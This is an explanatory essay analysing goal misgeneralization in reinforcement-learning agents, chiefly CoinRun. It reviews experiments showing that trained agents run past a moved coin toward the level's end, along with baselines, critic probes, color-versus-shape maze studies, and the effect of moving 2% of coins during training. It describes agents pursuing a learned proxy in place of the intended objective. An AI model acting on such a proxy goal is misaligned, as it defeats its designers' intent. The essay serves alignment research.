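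The same paper has a second experiment that resembles CoinRun in a different way. One agent trained to collect a reward placed anywhere in a square room, and another trained with the reward only in the southern quadrant. When the researchers moved the reward themselves, the first agent collected it about 99% of the time in every quadrant. The second collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

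As in CoinRun, training had tied the reward to one part of the space, and success fell when the reward was elsewhere. But the researchers recorded only whether the agent collected the reward. An agent that went south and waited there would get the same score as one that ran into a wall, so these figures can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure to navigate.

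## What do trained agents do when the coin is moved?

Moving the coin changes its position, K, but not the trained agent. We can write this as do(K = random place). If an agent steers towards the coin, its path should change when K changes. If it ignores the coin, its path should stay much the same, and it should get the coin only by chance.

### The moved-coin test

Langosco and colleagues first tested agents trained only on standard levels. Training each agent took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place.

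The agents generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, although they sometimes ran into the coin on the way. In the conference version, Langosco and colleagues note that the behavior was consistent across ten random seeds, so it wasn't specific to one training run. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that a separate group got the same result with the coin in the middle of the level.

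In standard levels, reaching the end and getting the coin always went together. With the coin in the middle, an agent can do both only by reaching the end first and then turning back for the coin, because touching the coin still ends the episode.

Many episodes are uninformative because the game stops when the agent touches the coin. If this happens in the middle of a level, we can't tell whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end wall. Episodes are informative when the coin is off the easiest route to the right. To know how common these are, we need the accidental pick-up rate, which is how often an agent that ignores the coin touches it anyway on its way right.

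### Why 59% is a low score

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training with the same number of levels and time steps, then tested their agent on 50,000 different levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. From this figure alone, a reader might conclude that the agent had partly learned the intended objective, or that it went for the coin in most levels and failed in the rest.

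For comparison, they wrote a scripted policy that needs no training and takes no input from the screen. It picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so a character can reach more than half of the moved coins by heading right without seeing where it is going.

The accidental rate is so high for two reasons. A character going from left to right passes every horizontal position in the level, so it misses a coin only by going over or under it. And a moved coin is usually closer to the start than the end is, so the character doesn't have to survive as long. The scripted policy would probably die in many levels before reaching the end, but it gets a full score if it touches the coin first.

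An agent that sought the coin should do much better than 59%. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found that agents trained on enough levels play standard CoinRun almost perfectly. If an agent with those skills also sought the coin, it would fail only when it made a mistake or when the coin was in an unusually awkward place. Some coins may well be harder to reach than the end of the level, since the agent could have to climb or go back for them, but it is hard to believe that 40% of them are.

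### At the right-hand wall

The recorded runs are better evidence than the success rate. In one short level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the trained agent jumps over the coin, reaches the wall at the right end and keeps jumping against it. The coin behind it is still visible in the picture, but the agent never turns back.

This rules out some explanations in which the agent seeks the coin but fails to get it. An agent that ran past a coin at full speed might have noticed it too late to stop, but this one has the rest of its 1,000 time steps to go back. The agent has no memory, but it doesn't need any to find the coin, which is still on screen. The coin is also within reach, because another agent in the same paper, which had learned to seek the coin, went back from the same wall and got it.

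A second level is harder to classify. The coin is near some monsters, and the trained agent stays on the left, away from them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to go right has to survive getting past the monsters, whereas one whose goal is the coin can jump straight to it, because reaching it ends the episode. On this reading, the agent has the wrong goal but seems to lack capability, since it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Counting outcomes would therefore miss some cases of a wrong goal.

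### How to count a failure

An agent in a moved-coin level can get the coin, reach the end without it, or do neither because it dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues count only the second outcome as goal misgeneralization, so an agent that falls into a chasm doesn't add to the misgeneralization rate. They also measure capability failures, but on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. Because the two rates come from different levels, we can't subtract them from 100% to find how often the agent got a moved coin.

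*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes similar care with other games. It scores each policy by the intended objective, tests whether the policy can still play on levels where the intended objective and the proxy goal call for the same behavior, and measures how well the policy does by the proxy goal. In one game, Keys and Chests, the player needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a policy that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. The corresponding check in CoinRun is whether an agent that misses the coin reaches the end of the level.

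Armstrong and colleagues count the first outcome, getting the coin. Their score is simple and gives the agent's average reward directly, but it groups together the remaining 40.87% of levels, where the agent ran past the coin, died, or got stuck.

### Two baselines

The groups also estimated the accidental pick-up rate in different ways. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would pick up the coin if it were invisible, and used this to calculate how often an agent that completely ignores the coin would misgeneralize. Their real agents misgeneralized somewhat less often than this, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training.

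Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is "quite different" from the earlier one. They say one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the two papers used different baselines, and they defend their own scoring as reasonable. Both groups conclude that the agent goes right and picks up coins by accident.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome counted | reaching the end without the coin | getting the coin |
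| Comparison | an agent that treats the coin as invisible | a script that moves or jumps right at random |
| Result for the trained agent | misgeneralizes less often than the comparison | 59.13%, against 55.50% for the script |
| What else could explain the gap | more deaths or stuck agents when the coin is visible | better dodging than the script |

The invisible coin is the better control for skill. If the trained agent played those runs, as seems likely, it dodged obstacles as well as usual and took its usual route, and the only difference was that it couldn't see the coin. In the diagram, making the coin invisible removes any influence of K on P before contact. The scripted policy controls for reaching the coin by chance while going right, but it can't see obstacles, so it differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in the ability to notice a coin.

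### Is the agent slightly attracted to the coin?

Both comparisons show a small gap in the direction we would expect if the agent were slightly attracted to the coin. In the test by Armstrong and colleagues, the gap is 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the agent's score is about 0.2 points, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise if the script played a similar number of levels. However, the test used only one trained agent, and another training run could give a different gap.

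If attraction to the coin explained the entire gap of 3.63 percentage points, the attraction would be very weak. The script missed the coin in 44.5% of levels, and 3.63 is about 8% of 44.5, so the trained agent would be seeking out the coin in roughly one in twelve of the levels where it wouldn't have reached the coin by luck.

But the calculation assumes that the trained agent and the script would have the same accidental pick-up rate, which is unlikely. Armstrong and colleagues themselves think the gap may be entirely due to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. To get a coin by accident, a character has to survive as far as the coin and then touch it. The chance of getting it is the product of the two probabilities, as in this example, where the first two columns are invented:

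| Policy | Survives as far as the coin | Touches the coin if it gets that far | Gets the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 75% | 74% | 55.5% |
| Trained agent, same luck | 95% | 74% | 70.3% |
| Trained agent, less luck | 95% | 62% | 58.9% |

Neither trained agent in the table is attracted to the coin. Better survival alone could have produced a much larger gap than the real one. In the third row, which is close to the measured 59.13%, the trained agent touches the coin less often than the script does once it gets there. This could happen if the script hops constantly while the trained agent takes a cleaner route and clears the coin in one jump. We don't know the true values, so we can infer almost nothing about attraction from the gap of 3.63 points.

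The gap that Langosco and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, because their baseline doesn't have this problem with skill, though it has another. Their agents reached the end without the coin less often than the baseline predicted. They may have got the coin more often, or they may have died or got stuck more often, for example because a coin in the middle of a level was unfamiliar and upset their timing. The rate of capability failures doesn't show which happened, since it comes from levels where the coin is usually at the end.

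A cleaner experiment would run the same frozen network twice on each moved-coin level, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and record all three outcomes. CoinRun is deterministic, so if the agent's random choices were also the same in both runs, the two paths would be identical until seeing the coin first changed the agent's action. We could then see whether that change took the agent towards the coin. Neither paper reports this comparison.

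Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on standard levels and ran it on 1,000 seeds with randomly placed coins. Whenever the agent was uncertain, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chose the action. In one version, the first agent counted as uncertain when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold set from its play in standard levels.

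The agent asked for help most often at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may realize at the wall that there is no coin to find. A simpler explanation is that the agent had almost no practice standing at the wall without a coin beside it, because each training episode ended as soon as it touched the coin there. Either way, a coin in the middle of the level was just as new to the agent but hardly affected its confidence.

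Trinh and colleagues also trained a controller on moved-coin levels to choose which of the two agents acts at each step. One version, which received the game picture, chose the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another version received only the first agent's internal features, from the next-to-last layer of its network. It chose the second agent 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the first agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

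That conclusion is a little too strong, because asking for help near ledges worked so well that training put little pressure on the controller to use a faint trace of the coin in the features. A trace could also exist in an earlier layer. Still, an agent strongly attracted to coins would need some internal signal that a coin was there, and a clear signal would probably have been useful to the controller. The evidence allows for a slight attraction but gives no good reason to believe in one.

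### What the test says about the diagram

Once the coin was moved, E and Y no longer always occurred together, which confirms that reaching the end doesn't produce the reward. The test also shows that, for the agents Langosco and colleagues tested, K has little or no influence on P, the character's path, before contact. Play in standard levels couldn't reveal this. The agents could still cross the levels, so whatever their paths did depend on must have still been present after the move.

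Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, go further and use the test to judge what the agent intended. By their definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. We can therefore test whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing it and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. Ward and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as continuing to the end of the level even with the coin "directly in front of the agent", and conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin.

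The experiment fits this definition only loosely. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place, which makes it available but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it. If the coin were directly in front of an agent moving right, the agent would touch it and the episode would end, whatever the agent intended. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would have to check combinations of outcomes, which isn't feasible. Their more careful conclusion is that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent to go to the end, and the runs in which the agent went past the coin support this.

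Another of their examples shows a further difficulty. Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the way to his uncle's house he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. What someone intends depends on how they understand the situation, and the same could be true of a CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognize it elsewhere. Such an agent would run past a moved coin just like an agent that had never responded to coins. Both cases would count as goal misgeneralization, though the agents would have learned different things.

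Moving the coin also doesn't show which proxy goal the agent has. The agent could be trying to go right, reach the end of the level, or head for a tall wall that faces left, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues raise. The intervention changed only K, so the wall is still at the end of the level and the end is still on the right. An agent with any of these goals would therefore run past the coin. To tell these proxies apart, an experimenter has to change the wall too.

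## Which proxy did the agent learn, and why that one?

An agent that runs past a moved coin may be trying to go right, to reach the end wall, or to reach the spot just in front of that wall where the coin had always been. An agent with any of these goals would take much the same route through a standard level.

So far the diagram has no variable for the wall, because the wall is always at L. We can add one between L and the path P:

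L → wall → P

An agent that heads for either the wall or the coin's usual place needs the arrow from the wall to P. Levels vary in length and the agent has no memory, so it can't find the coin's usual place by counting tiles. It has to recognize the place by what is nearby, mainly the wall. An agent that just goes right only has to see the obstacles ahead of it, and the wall affects its path only by blocking it, as a crate would.

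| Proxy goal | What the agent has to see | Expected behavior if the wall isn't solid |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | obstacles | continues through the wall |
| Reach the end wall | obstacles and the wall | stays at the wall |
| Reach the coin's usual place | obstacles and whatever marks the place | stays just in front of the wall |

### A wall the agent can pass through

A solid wall hides these differences because all three agents end up beside it. Langosco and colleagues therefore ran their agent in levels where it could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. An agent that stopped at 3% of such walls would have about a 3% chance of never stopping in 114 encounters.

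The result fits "go right" best, but it doesn't completely rule out the other two goals. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never learned what to do after arriving. An agent that had been aiming for the wall might go through it just because it was still pressing the same buttons. A stricter test would put the wall in a different direction, such as left of the start, and see whether the agent turned around.

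### What the critic predicts

The wall test is about the actor, which chooses the moves. The critic, which predicts future reward, could have learned something different.

In standard levels, an accurate critic's prediction depends on the coin's value (10), the success rate (about 98%) and the discount factor (0.999). With 100 steps to go, the prediction should be 10 × 0.98 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 8.9. Just before the coin, it should be almost 10. (The training software rescales rewards, which changes these numbers but not their ratio.) The critic therefore has to distinguish the end of a level from the rest of it. The wall and the coin both mark the end, and they always appeared together in training, so a critic could use either one equally accurately.

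Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's predictions over 950 images. The predictions rose at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no detectable difference. The critic seems to recognize the end of a level by the wall, or something else that is always there, rather than by the coin.

The researchers had first tried this on a single episode, described in the forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). They plotted the critic's prediction as the agent crossed a moved-coin level and thought it "plausible though not certain" that the critic reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the wall. A commenter asked whether they had tried more than one episode. The average over 950 images addresses that concern well, although it could still miss a very small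 reaction to the coin.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) uses the same kind of test on a PPO agent in Crafter, a survival game. The researchers changed one thing at a time in a game state and recorded how the critic's prediction changed. They found that the critic had learned when a diamond can be collected and that food and water affect health. So a PPO critic can learn specific facts about objects. The critic in CoinRun did not need to learn about the coin, because every coin in training had a wall beside it.

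### Attribution maps

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's prediction would change if a given pixel in a picture changed slightly. They divided the values by the largest one in each picture and blurred the results to make them readable. The end wall stood out strongly in both standard and moved-coin levels, while the coin, enemies and saws stood out occasionally.

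The maps use different colors for pixels that raise the prediction and pixels that lower it, but this distinction was hard to interpret. Even saws sometimes seemed to raise the prediction, so Langosco and colleagues considered only the size of each effect. They concluded that the wall appears to affect the critic's prediction more than the coin does, and that the coin might still have some effect. The 950 images are better evidence because they show what happens with and without the coin, while a map shows only the effect of tiny changes in brightness.

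In an earlier forum post, jbkjr and Langosco tried to look inside a CoinRun network, but they called their results "somewhat inconclusive". They used a trained model and tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues of what a CoinRun network responds to. In standard levels, the model seemed to assign the coin positive value, and one of its features, or patterns of internal activity, clearly detected coins. In moved-coin levels, the coin generally lost its positive value, and coins appeared in several features, mixed with saws or colored ground.

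Hilton pointed out in a comment that the experiment had mixed the two versions of CoinRun. His model had trained on the 2018 version, which has painted speed squares, but the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them. The test images therefore differed from the training images in more than the position of the coin.

Hilton was also concerned that jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much value the critic gave them, so they might have missed a coin feature whose effect had weakened. And if the coin did have less effect on the critic, either the network detected it less well or the critic gave the detection less weight. He suspected a mixture of both. He had no doubt, however, that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. As of September 2025, jbkjr and Langosco had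 not replied under the post.

The version problem doesn't affect the published results. For the conference paper, Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on the Procgen version and used a simpler method to make the maps. Hilton's question about detection and weight still applies, because a map of the critic's output doesn't show where in the network the coin loses its influence.

When jbkjr and Langosco let the borrowed model play levels where the coin had been moved, it ignored the coin and went to the end, just like their own agents. So a network can have a feature that detects coins in standard levels and still run past a moved coin.

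Something similar happens in Maze, the Procgen game with a mouse and cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent that often goes to the top right of the maze, where the cheese was in training. Some channels in its network track where the cheese actually is. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. When the cheese in that maze was at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. A follow-up post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, notes that selectively switching off these "cheese channels" can redirect the agent. So the network contained information about the cheese that affected what the agent did, but the agent still often went to the top right.

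More recent work on CoinRun networks adds little to this question. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what five kinds of agent attend to in the game. Each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, which is probably too little to produce the general skill that goal misgeneralization requires.

### Different proxies for the actor and the critic

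The critic seems to have learned to value the end wall, and the actor to go right. The way PPO works could explain how a critic that values the wall trains an actor that ignores it, but this explanation is apparently untested.

Once the critic predicts more reward at the wall, moves that bring the wall into view get positive δs, and nearly all of those moves are to the right. Over time, PPO passes this credit back to earlier moves. The critic's prediction has to change as the agent nears the end of the level, so the critic needs some way to recognize the end. The actor, however, should go right at both the start and the end, so it can ignore anything that distinguishes them.

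The policy and the critic conflict only in situations that never came up in training. If the critic's prediction falls once the character is past the wall, going through the wall is a mistake by that measure. PPO would have corrected this during training, but no agent got past a wall then, and after training the critic doesn't affect the agent's moves. jbkjr and Langosco write that the policy can in theory choose actions that the value function "deems suboptimal".

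Adding a single "learned goal" variable to the diagram with an arrow to P would therefore be too simple. The actor determines the path and depends mainly on the obstacles. The critic depends on the wall and influences the path only through the actor's training. An experimenter who looked only at the critic would think the agent was trying to reach the wall, and would wrongly expect it to stop there.

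### What the diagram leaves open

The diagram does not explain why training led to these proxies instead of the coin. It shows only that the agent could learn the wrong goal, because E = Y in every standard level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a related result, that goal misgeneralization is possible even when training comes close to maximizing the average reward.

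What happens in practice depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Koch and colleagues list several factors that should make an agent more likely to learn a proxy:

- the proxy is simpler than the real reward
- the real reward comes rarely, while the proxy gives a signal often
- the real reward is hard to predict without using the proxy, which is itself easy to predict

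They also suggest that larger networks may be less likely to learn a proxy when the real reward is hard to predict, because larger networks can model that reward better. They leave these factors to further experiments, most of which still don't seem to exist for CoinRun.

### Is going right simpler?

Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learns to "go right" because the actions are simple, since it just moves as far right as it can. But the coin is visually simple, since it is a single yellow object that looks much the same in every level. We can't predict which goal a preference for simplicity would favor unless we know which kind of simplicity matters for the network.

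The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* tries to make this more precise. In a network with only three parameters, a simple goal that fixes one parameter can be met by a whole surface of settings, while a more complex goal that fixes two can be met only along a line. Training should therefore be more likely to end up on the surface. The post presents this as an untested guess. Its CoinRun example also makes the comparison too easy, because it compares "go to end of level" with "pick up coin and go to end of level", which is bound to be more complex. The real alternative is "go to the coin", and it isn't obvious that this goal fixes more parameters.

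Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, develop a mathematical theory of the same idea. For an idealized learner that weighs up all possible settings of a network, they show that a group of similar policies gets a score of approximately

F = nG + λ log n

The learner favors policies with a low F. n is the number of episodes so far, and G is the regret, or how far the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible. λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. λ is low when a large volume of nearby settings does almost equally well, as on the surface in the example above.

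In standard CoinRun, going right and going for the coin have the same regret if the agent is equally skilled at both. Their nG terms are then equal, so their values of F differ only in the λ log n term. The learner weights each policy in proportion to e^(−F), which gives each a relative weight of about n^(−λ). If λ were 1 lower for going right, that policy would have roughly a million times the weight of going for the coin after a million episodes. Training for longer on the same levels would increase this ratio.

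Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a mouse looking for cheese in an open 11 by 11 grid. During training the cheese was sometimes in the top left corner and sometimes in a random place. For 25 agents, they estimated λ at different stages of training:

| What the agent does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Heads for the top left, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
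| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Agents typically went through these stages in this order, staying at each for a long time and then changing quite suddenly. The simplest policy, which ignores the cheese, is the grid equivalent of going right in CoinRun. When the cheese was in the corner in every training level, agents learned to go to the corner and kept doing so after the cheese moved.

This is the best evidence so far that simplicity matters, but it doesn't come from CoinRun. The formula describes an idealized learner, and Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how it relates to ordinary training is still an open question. They also used a more basic training method than PPO. Nobody seems to have estimated λ for a CoinRun agent, so we don't know whether going right has the lower value.

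adamShimi raised another difficulty in a comment under the 2021 post. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and these agents learned to go to that corner. Finding a way through a maze to a corner seems much more complex than always moving right. If simplicity explains which proxy an agent learns, it must be enough for the proxy to be simpler than the intended objective, even if it isn't especially simple in itself.

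### What the agent learns first

A commenter on the post about simple goals suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how complex they are. This is plausible in CoinRun. An untrained agent that tends to move right will sometimes reach the coin, and PPO will reinforce the moves that got it there. Once the agent gets the coin in nearly every level by going right, training has few errors left to correct and puts little pressure on the agent to learn anything about the coin.

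Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found an effect like this in small mazes. They trained agents with PPO to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second object. If the second object had the same color or shape as the first, the agents came to value the shared feature more strongly, but they valued the new feature much less than they would have if the objects had shared neither.

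If going right and seeing the coin behave like two features of this kind, early success at going right would hinder learning about the coin. This is an extrapolation because going right is not a visual feature like color or shape, and because standard CoinRun training has only one stage.

### More frequent signals and a limited view

The coin gives a reward once per episode, while an agent that goes right makes progress on almost every step. The second factor that Koch and colleagues list is based on this difference. However, since CoinRun gives no reward for progress, frequent signals can help the proxy only through the critic, whose predictions rise as the end gets closer. If the critic responded to coins, its predictions would rise in the same way as the agent approached one. One could test this explanation by training some agents on short levels and others on long ones, but there don't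 seem to be any published results from such a test.

The agent's limited view may also favor the proxy, though this is an inference from the game's design, not an experimental finding. Suppose the picture shows 7 tiles to the right of the character and the coin is at tile 48. For the first 41 tiles the coin is off screen, and going right is the correct move both for getting the coin and for reaching the end. Going right is still correct for the last 7 tiles, when the coin is visible. The actor can therefore learn almost everything it needs from pictures that don't contain a coin, and it already has a rule that works by the time the coin appears.

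A limited view can't be necessary for learning the wrong goal, though. The mouse in the grid experiment sees the whole grid, and its input has a separate layer that marks the cheese, but it still learns to go to the corner if the cheese is always there. The limited view in CoinRun can at most make an existing problem worse. Researchers could easily check this with the game's option to show the full level, by training one agent with each view on standard levels and then moving the coin.

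### Color or shape?

In CoinRun, one of the competing goals is a position and the other is an object. To test how agents choose when position can't help them, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow line in a random place, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The gem matched the original target's color and the line matched its shape, but the training reward didn't distinguish between the two features. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases. Koch and colleagues describe the experiment with different objects, a yellow gem in training and then a yellow star or a red gem, and again the agent followed the color.

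*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this seemingly clear evidence that the agent prefers color. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line disappear completely about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. In roughly half of the levels, the agent couldn't see the line, so it didn't have a real choice.

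Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed between agents, which determines the network's initial settings and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line.

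These agents probably chose the line because of how the network receives color, not because they were tracking shape. The picture reaches the network as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. An agent that uses the red grid has trouble detecting a green line and goes for the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid detects both objects, and in that grid the green line looks just like the yellow line it trained on.

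Which grid an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with a black background, and compared each agent's choice between red and green lines with its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the explanation is probably right but incomplete. One result contradicts it. When agents trained to find a red line on a black background had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, even though they could use only the red grid in training and so should all have learned the same thing. The researchers say they can't explain this.

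They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. A few behaved in ways that almost none of the others did. For example, only one agent both played well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young got the opposite result on color and shape. Their agents generally paid more attention to shape, and crosses had the strongest effect. They trained each agent with only one seed, but the pattern held across many combinations of objects. Both groups used PPO and the same general type of image-processing network, so these agents don't have a fixed preference for color. Their preference depends on details such as which shapes and colors are available and how clearly they appear in the image.

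Brown and Young also propose a simple model of how training divides value between features that predict the reward equally well. Each feature has a salience, a number for how easily the network picks it up, and in the simplest case its share of the value is proportional to the square of that number. If shape has a salience of 2 and color a salience of 1, shape gets four fifths of the value and color one fifth. A modest difference in salience therefore becomes a large difference in what the agent pursues. If the same applied to the CoinRun critic, a tall wall only somewhat more noticeable than a small coin would get most of the value.

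Random seeds seem to matter less in CoinRun than in the color mazes, since all ten training runs that Langosco and colleagues compared produced agents that ran past the coin. Red and green are almost interchangeable to a network, so chance can decide between them, but the bias towards going right must be fairly strong. Ten runs are too few to rule out exceptions. If each run had a 10% chance of producing an agent that went for the coin, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

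## Why does moving a few coins in training weaken the proxy so much?

In standard CoinRun training, an agent that runs to the end of the level gets the same reward as one that goes for the coin. Moving the coin in a few training levels gives the coin-seeking agent a very slightly higher average reward, and this difference changes what agents learn.

### The result at 2%

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin moved in 0 to 10% of levels (α) and tested them all on randomly placed coins. Agents trained with just 2% of coins moved ran past the coin to the end of the level far less often than agents trained with the coin always at the end. Larger shares reduced this failure further.

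The researchers published the rates as a chart, without a table of values. In a comment on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, which charts the same experiment, adamShimi read the failure rate at 2% as about a third of the rate at 0%. If that is right, Langosco and colleagues can fairly call the behavior "greatly improved", but it is too strong to say that the proxy has largely gone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes the even stronger claim that the 2% training "prevents goal misgeneralization". The remaining failures could come from an agent that seeks coins only when they are close to its route, or from one that notices some coins and misses others, and the failure rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

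adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins grew. He suggested that they had learned to do something more complicated than go right but weren't yet good at it. The change in levels may also contribute. The researchers measured this kind of failure on the training levels, and at α = 10% one training level in ten has a moved coin, which may be harder to reach than the end. An agent that climbs to a coin on a high ledge also takes risks that an agent running underneath avoids.

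It isn't entirely clear whether the program set the coin's position once per level or separately for each episode. The phrase "2% of training levels" in the chart's caption suggests once per level. In that case, 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels had a moved coin, which was in the same place every time the agent played that level. Training lasted 200 million steps, or roughly 2 million episodes at about 100 steps each. About 40,000 of those episodes would have had a moved coin, so the agent would have played each moved-coin level about 20 times. If the program set the position separately for each episode, the agent would still have played about 40,000 episodes with a moved coin, but with many more coin positions.

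The improvement carried over to the test levels, so the agents must have learned something more general than the solutions to 2,000 levels, which they could in principle have memorized. Learning something general from 2,000 examples is also plausible. In the experiments of Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, agents trained on only 2,000 standard levels got the coin in 91% of new ones.

### What changes in the diagram

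The switch W, which selects the placement rule, now takes both values during training. In most levels the coin is still at the end (K = L), but in a few it is somewhere else, so the combinations of outcomes that were missing from standard training can now occur. The table shows how often they would occur at α = 2% for two agents that never die, if the coin-ignoring agent touches 59% of moved coins by accident.

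| Outcome | Coin-ignoring agent | Coin-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end and gets the coin there | 98% | 98% |
| Gets the coin before the end | 1.18% | 2% |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 0.82% | 0% |
| Average reward | 9.918 | 10 |

Moving a few coins hardly weakens the correlation between reaching the end and getting the coin, which remains strong. But an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end no longer earn the same reward, so the training data now show which goal is rewarded. Whether an agent learns this depends on how training uses those data.

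It also matters which levels have the moved coins. If the program had moved the coin only in levels with a desert background, an agent could have learned to seek coins in deserts and run right everywhere else, and still earned full reward in training. The diagram would then need an arrow from the background to W. If the program picks the levels at random, there is no such arrow, and the agent can tell which rule applies only by looking at the coin. adamShimi asked whether the moved coins were in random levels or always in the first or last ones, but got no reply.

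### A loss of 0.08 points

We can calculate how much reward an agent gives up by ignoring the coin. It loses nothing in standard levels. In moved-coin levels it loses the coin's 10 points, except when it touches the coin by accident. If h is the accidental pick-up rate, the average loss per episode is at most

α × (1 − h) × 10

For h we can use 0.59, the rate at which the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues got moved coins.

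| Share of moved coins (α) | Largest average loss per episode |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.041 |
| 2% | 0.082 |
| 5% | 0.205 |
| 10% | 0.41 |

These are upper limits because they compare the coin-ignoring agent with one that gets every moved coin, and a real coin-seeker would sometimes die on the way.

When the coin is moved in 2% of training levels, ignoring moved coins loses the agent 0.08 points per episode, less than 1% of the maximum reward. But an agent that succeeds in 98% of standard levels loses only about 0.2 points per episode through mistakes there, so ignoring moved coins would make up nearly 30% of its total remaining loss. Once the agent can dodge and jump well, learning to notice coins is one of the few large improvements left.

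Going to the coin on sight also doesn't hurt the agent in a standard level, since the coin is where it was going anyway. The 98% of levels with the coin at the end therefore favor neither goal, so the other 2% can determine which goal the agent learns. The result might be different if seeking the coin put agents at a disadvantage in standard levels. For example, if they had to search every ledge for hidden coins, the time and danger in 98% of levels could easily outweigh the coins gained in 2%.

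### How the loss reaches the policy

PPO adjusts actions using δ, the reward on a step plus the change in the critic's prediction, rather than by comparing the average rewards of two finished policies. The effect of moved coins therefore also depends on what happens to δ when an agent meets one. The following account is inferred from how PPO works, because nobody seems to have examined the critic of an agent trained with 2% moved coins.

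Suppose the agent is 50 steps from the end of the level and the critic has learned from standard levels to ignore coins. The critic predicts a reward of 10 × 0.98 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 9.3. If the agent happens to touch a coin here, it gets 10 points and the episode ends, so δ is about 10 − 9.3 = 0.7. If it runs past the coin, δ stays near zero even though the agent has just missed out on 10 points, because the critic has no memory and, once the coin is off screen, the picture looks like any other from the middle of a level.

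The advantage of taking the coin is therefore about 0.7 at that moment, not 10. That is still large for CoinRun. A wasted step at the same point loses about 0.009 because it delays the expected reward by one step, so touching the coin is worth about as much as avoiding 70 wasted steps. Accidental pick-ups don't separate the two agents' rewards, but they give PPO a training signal that favours moves towards a coin.

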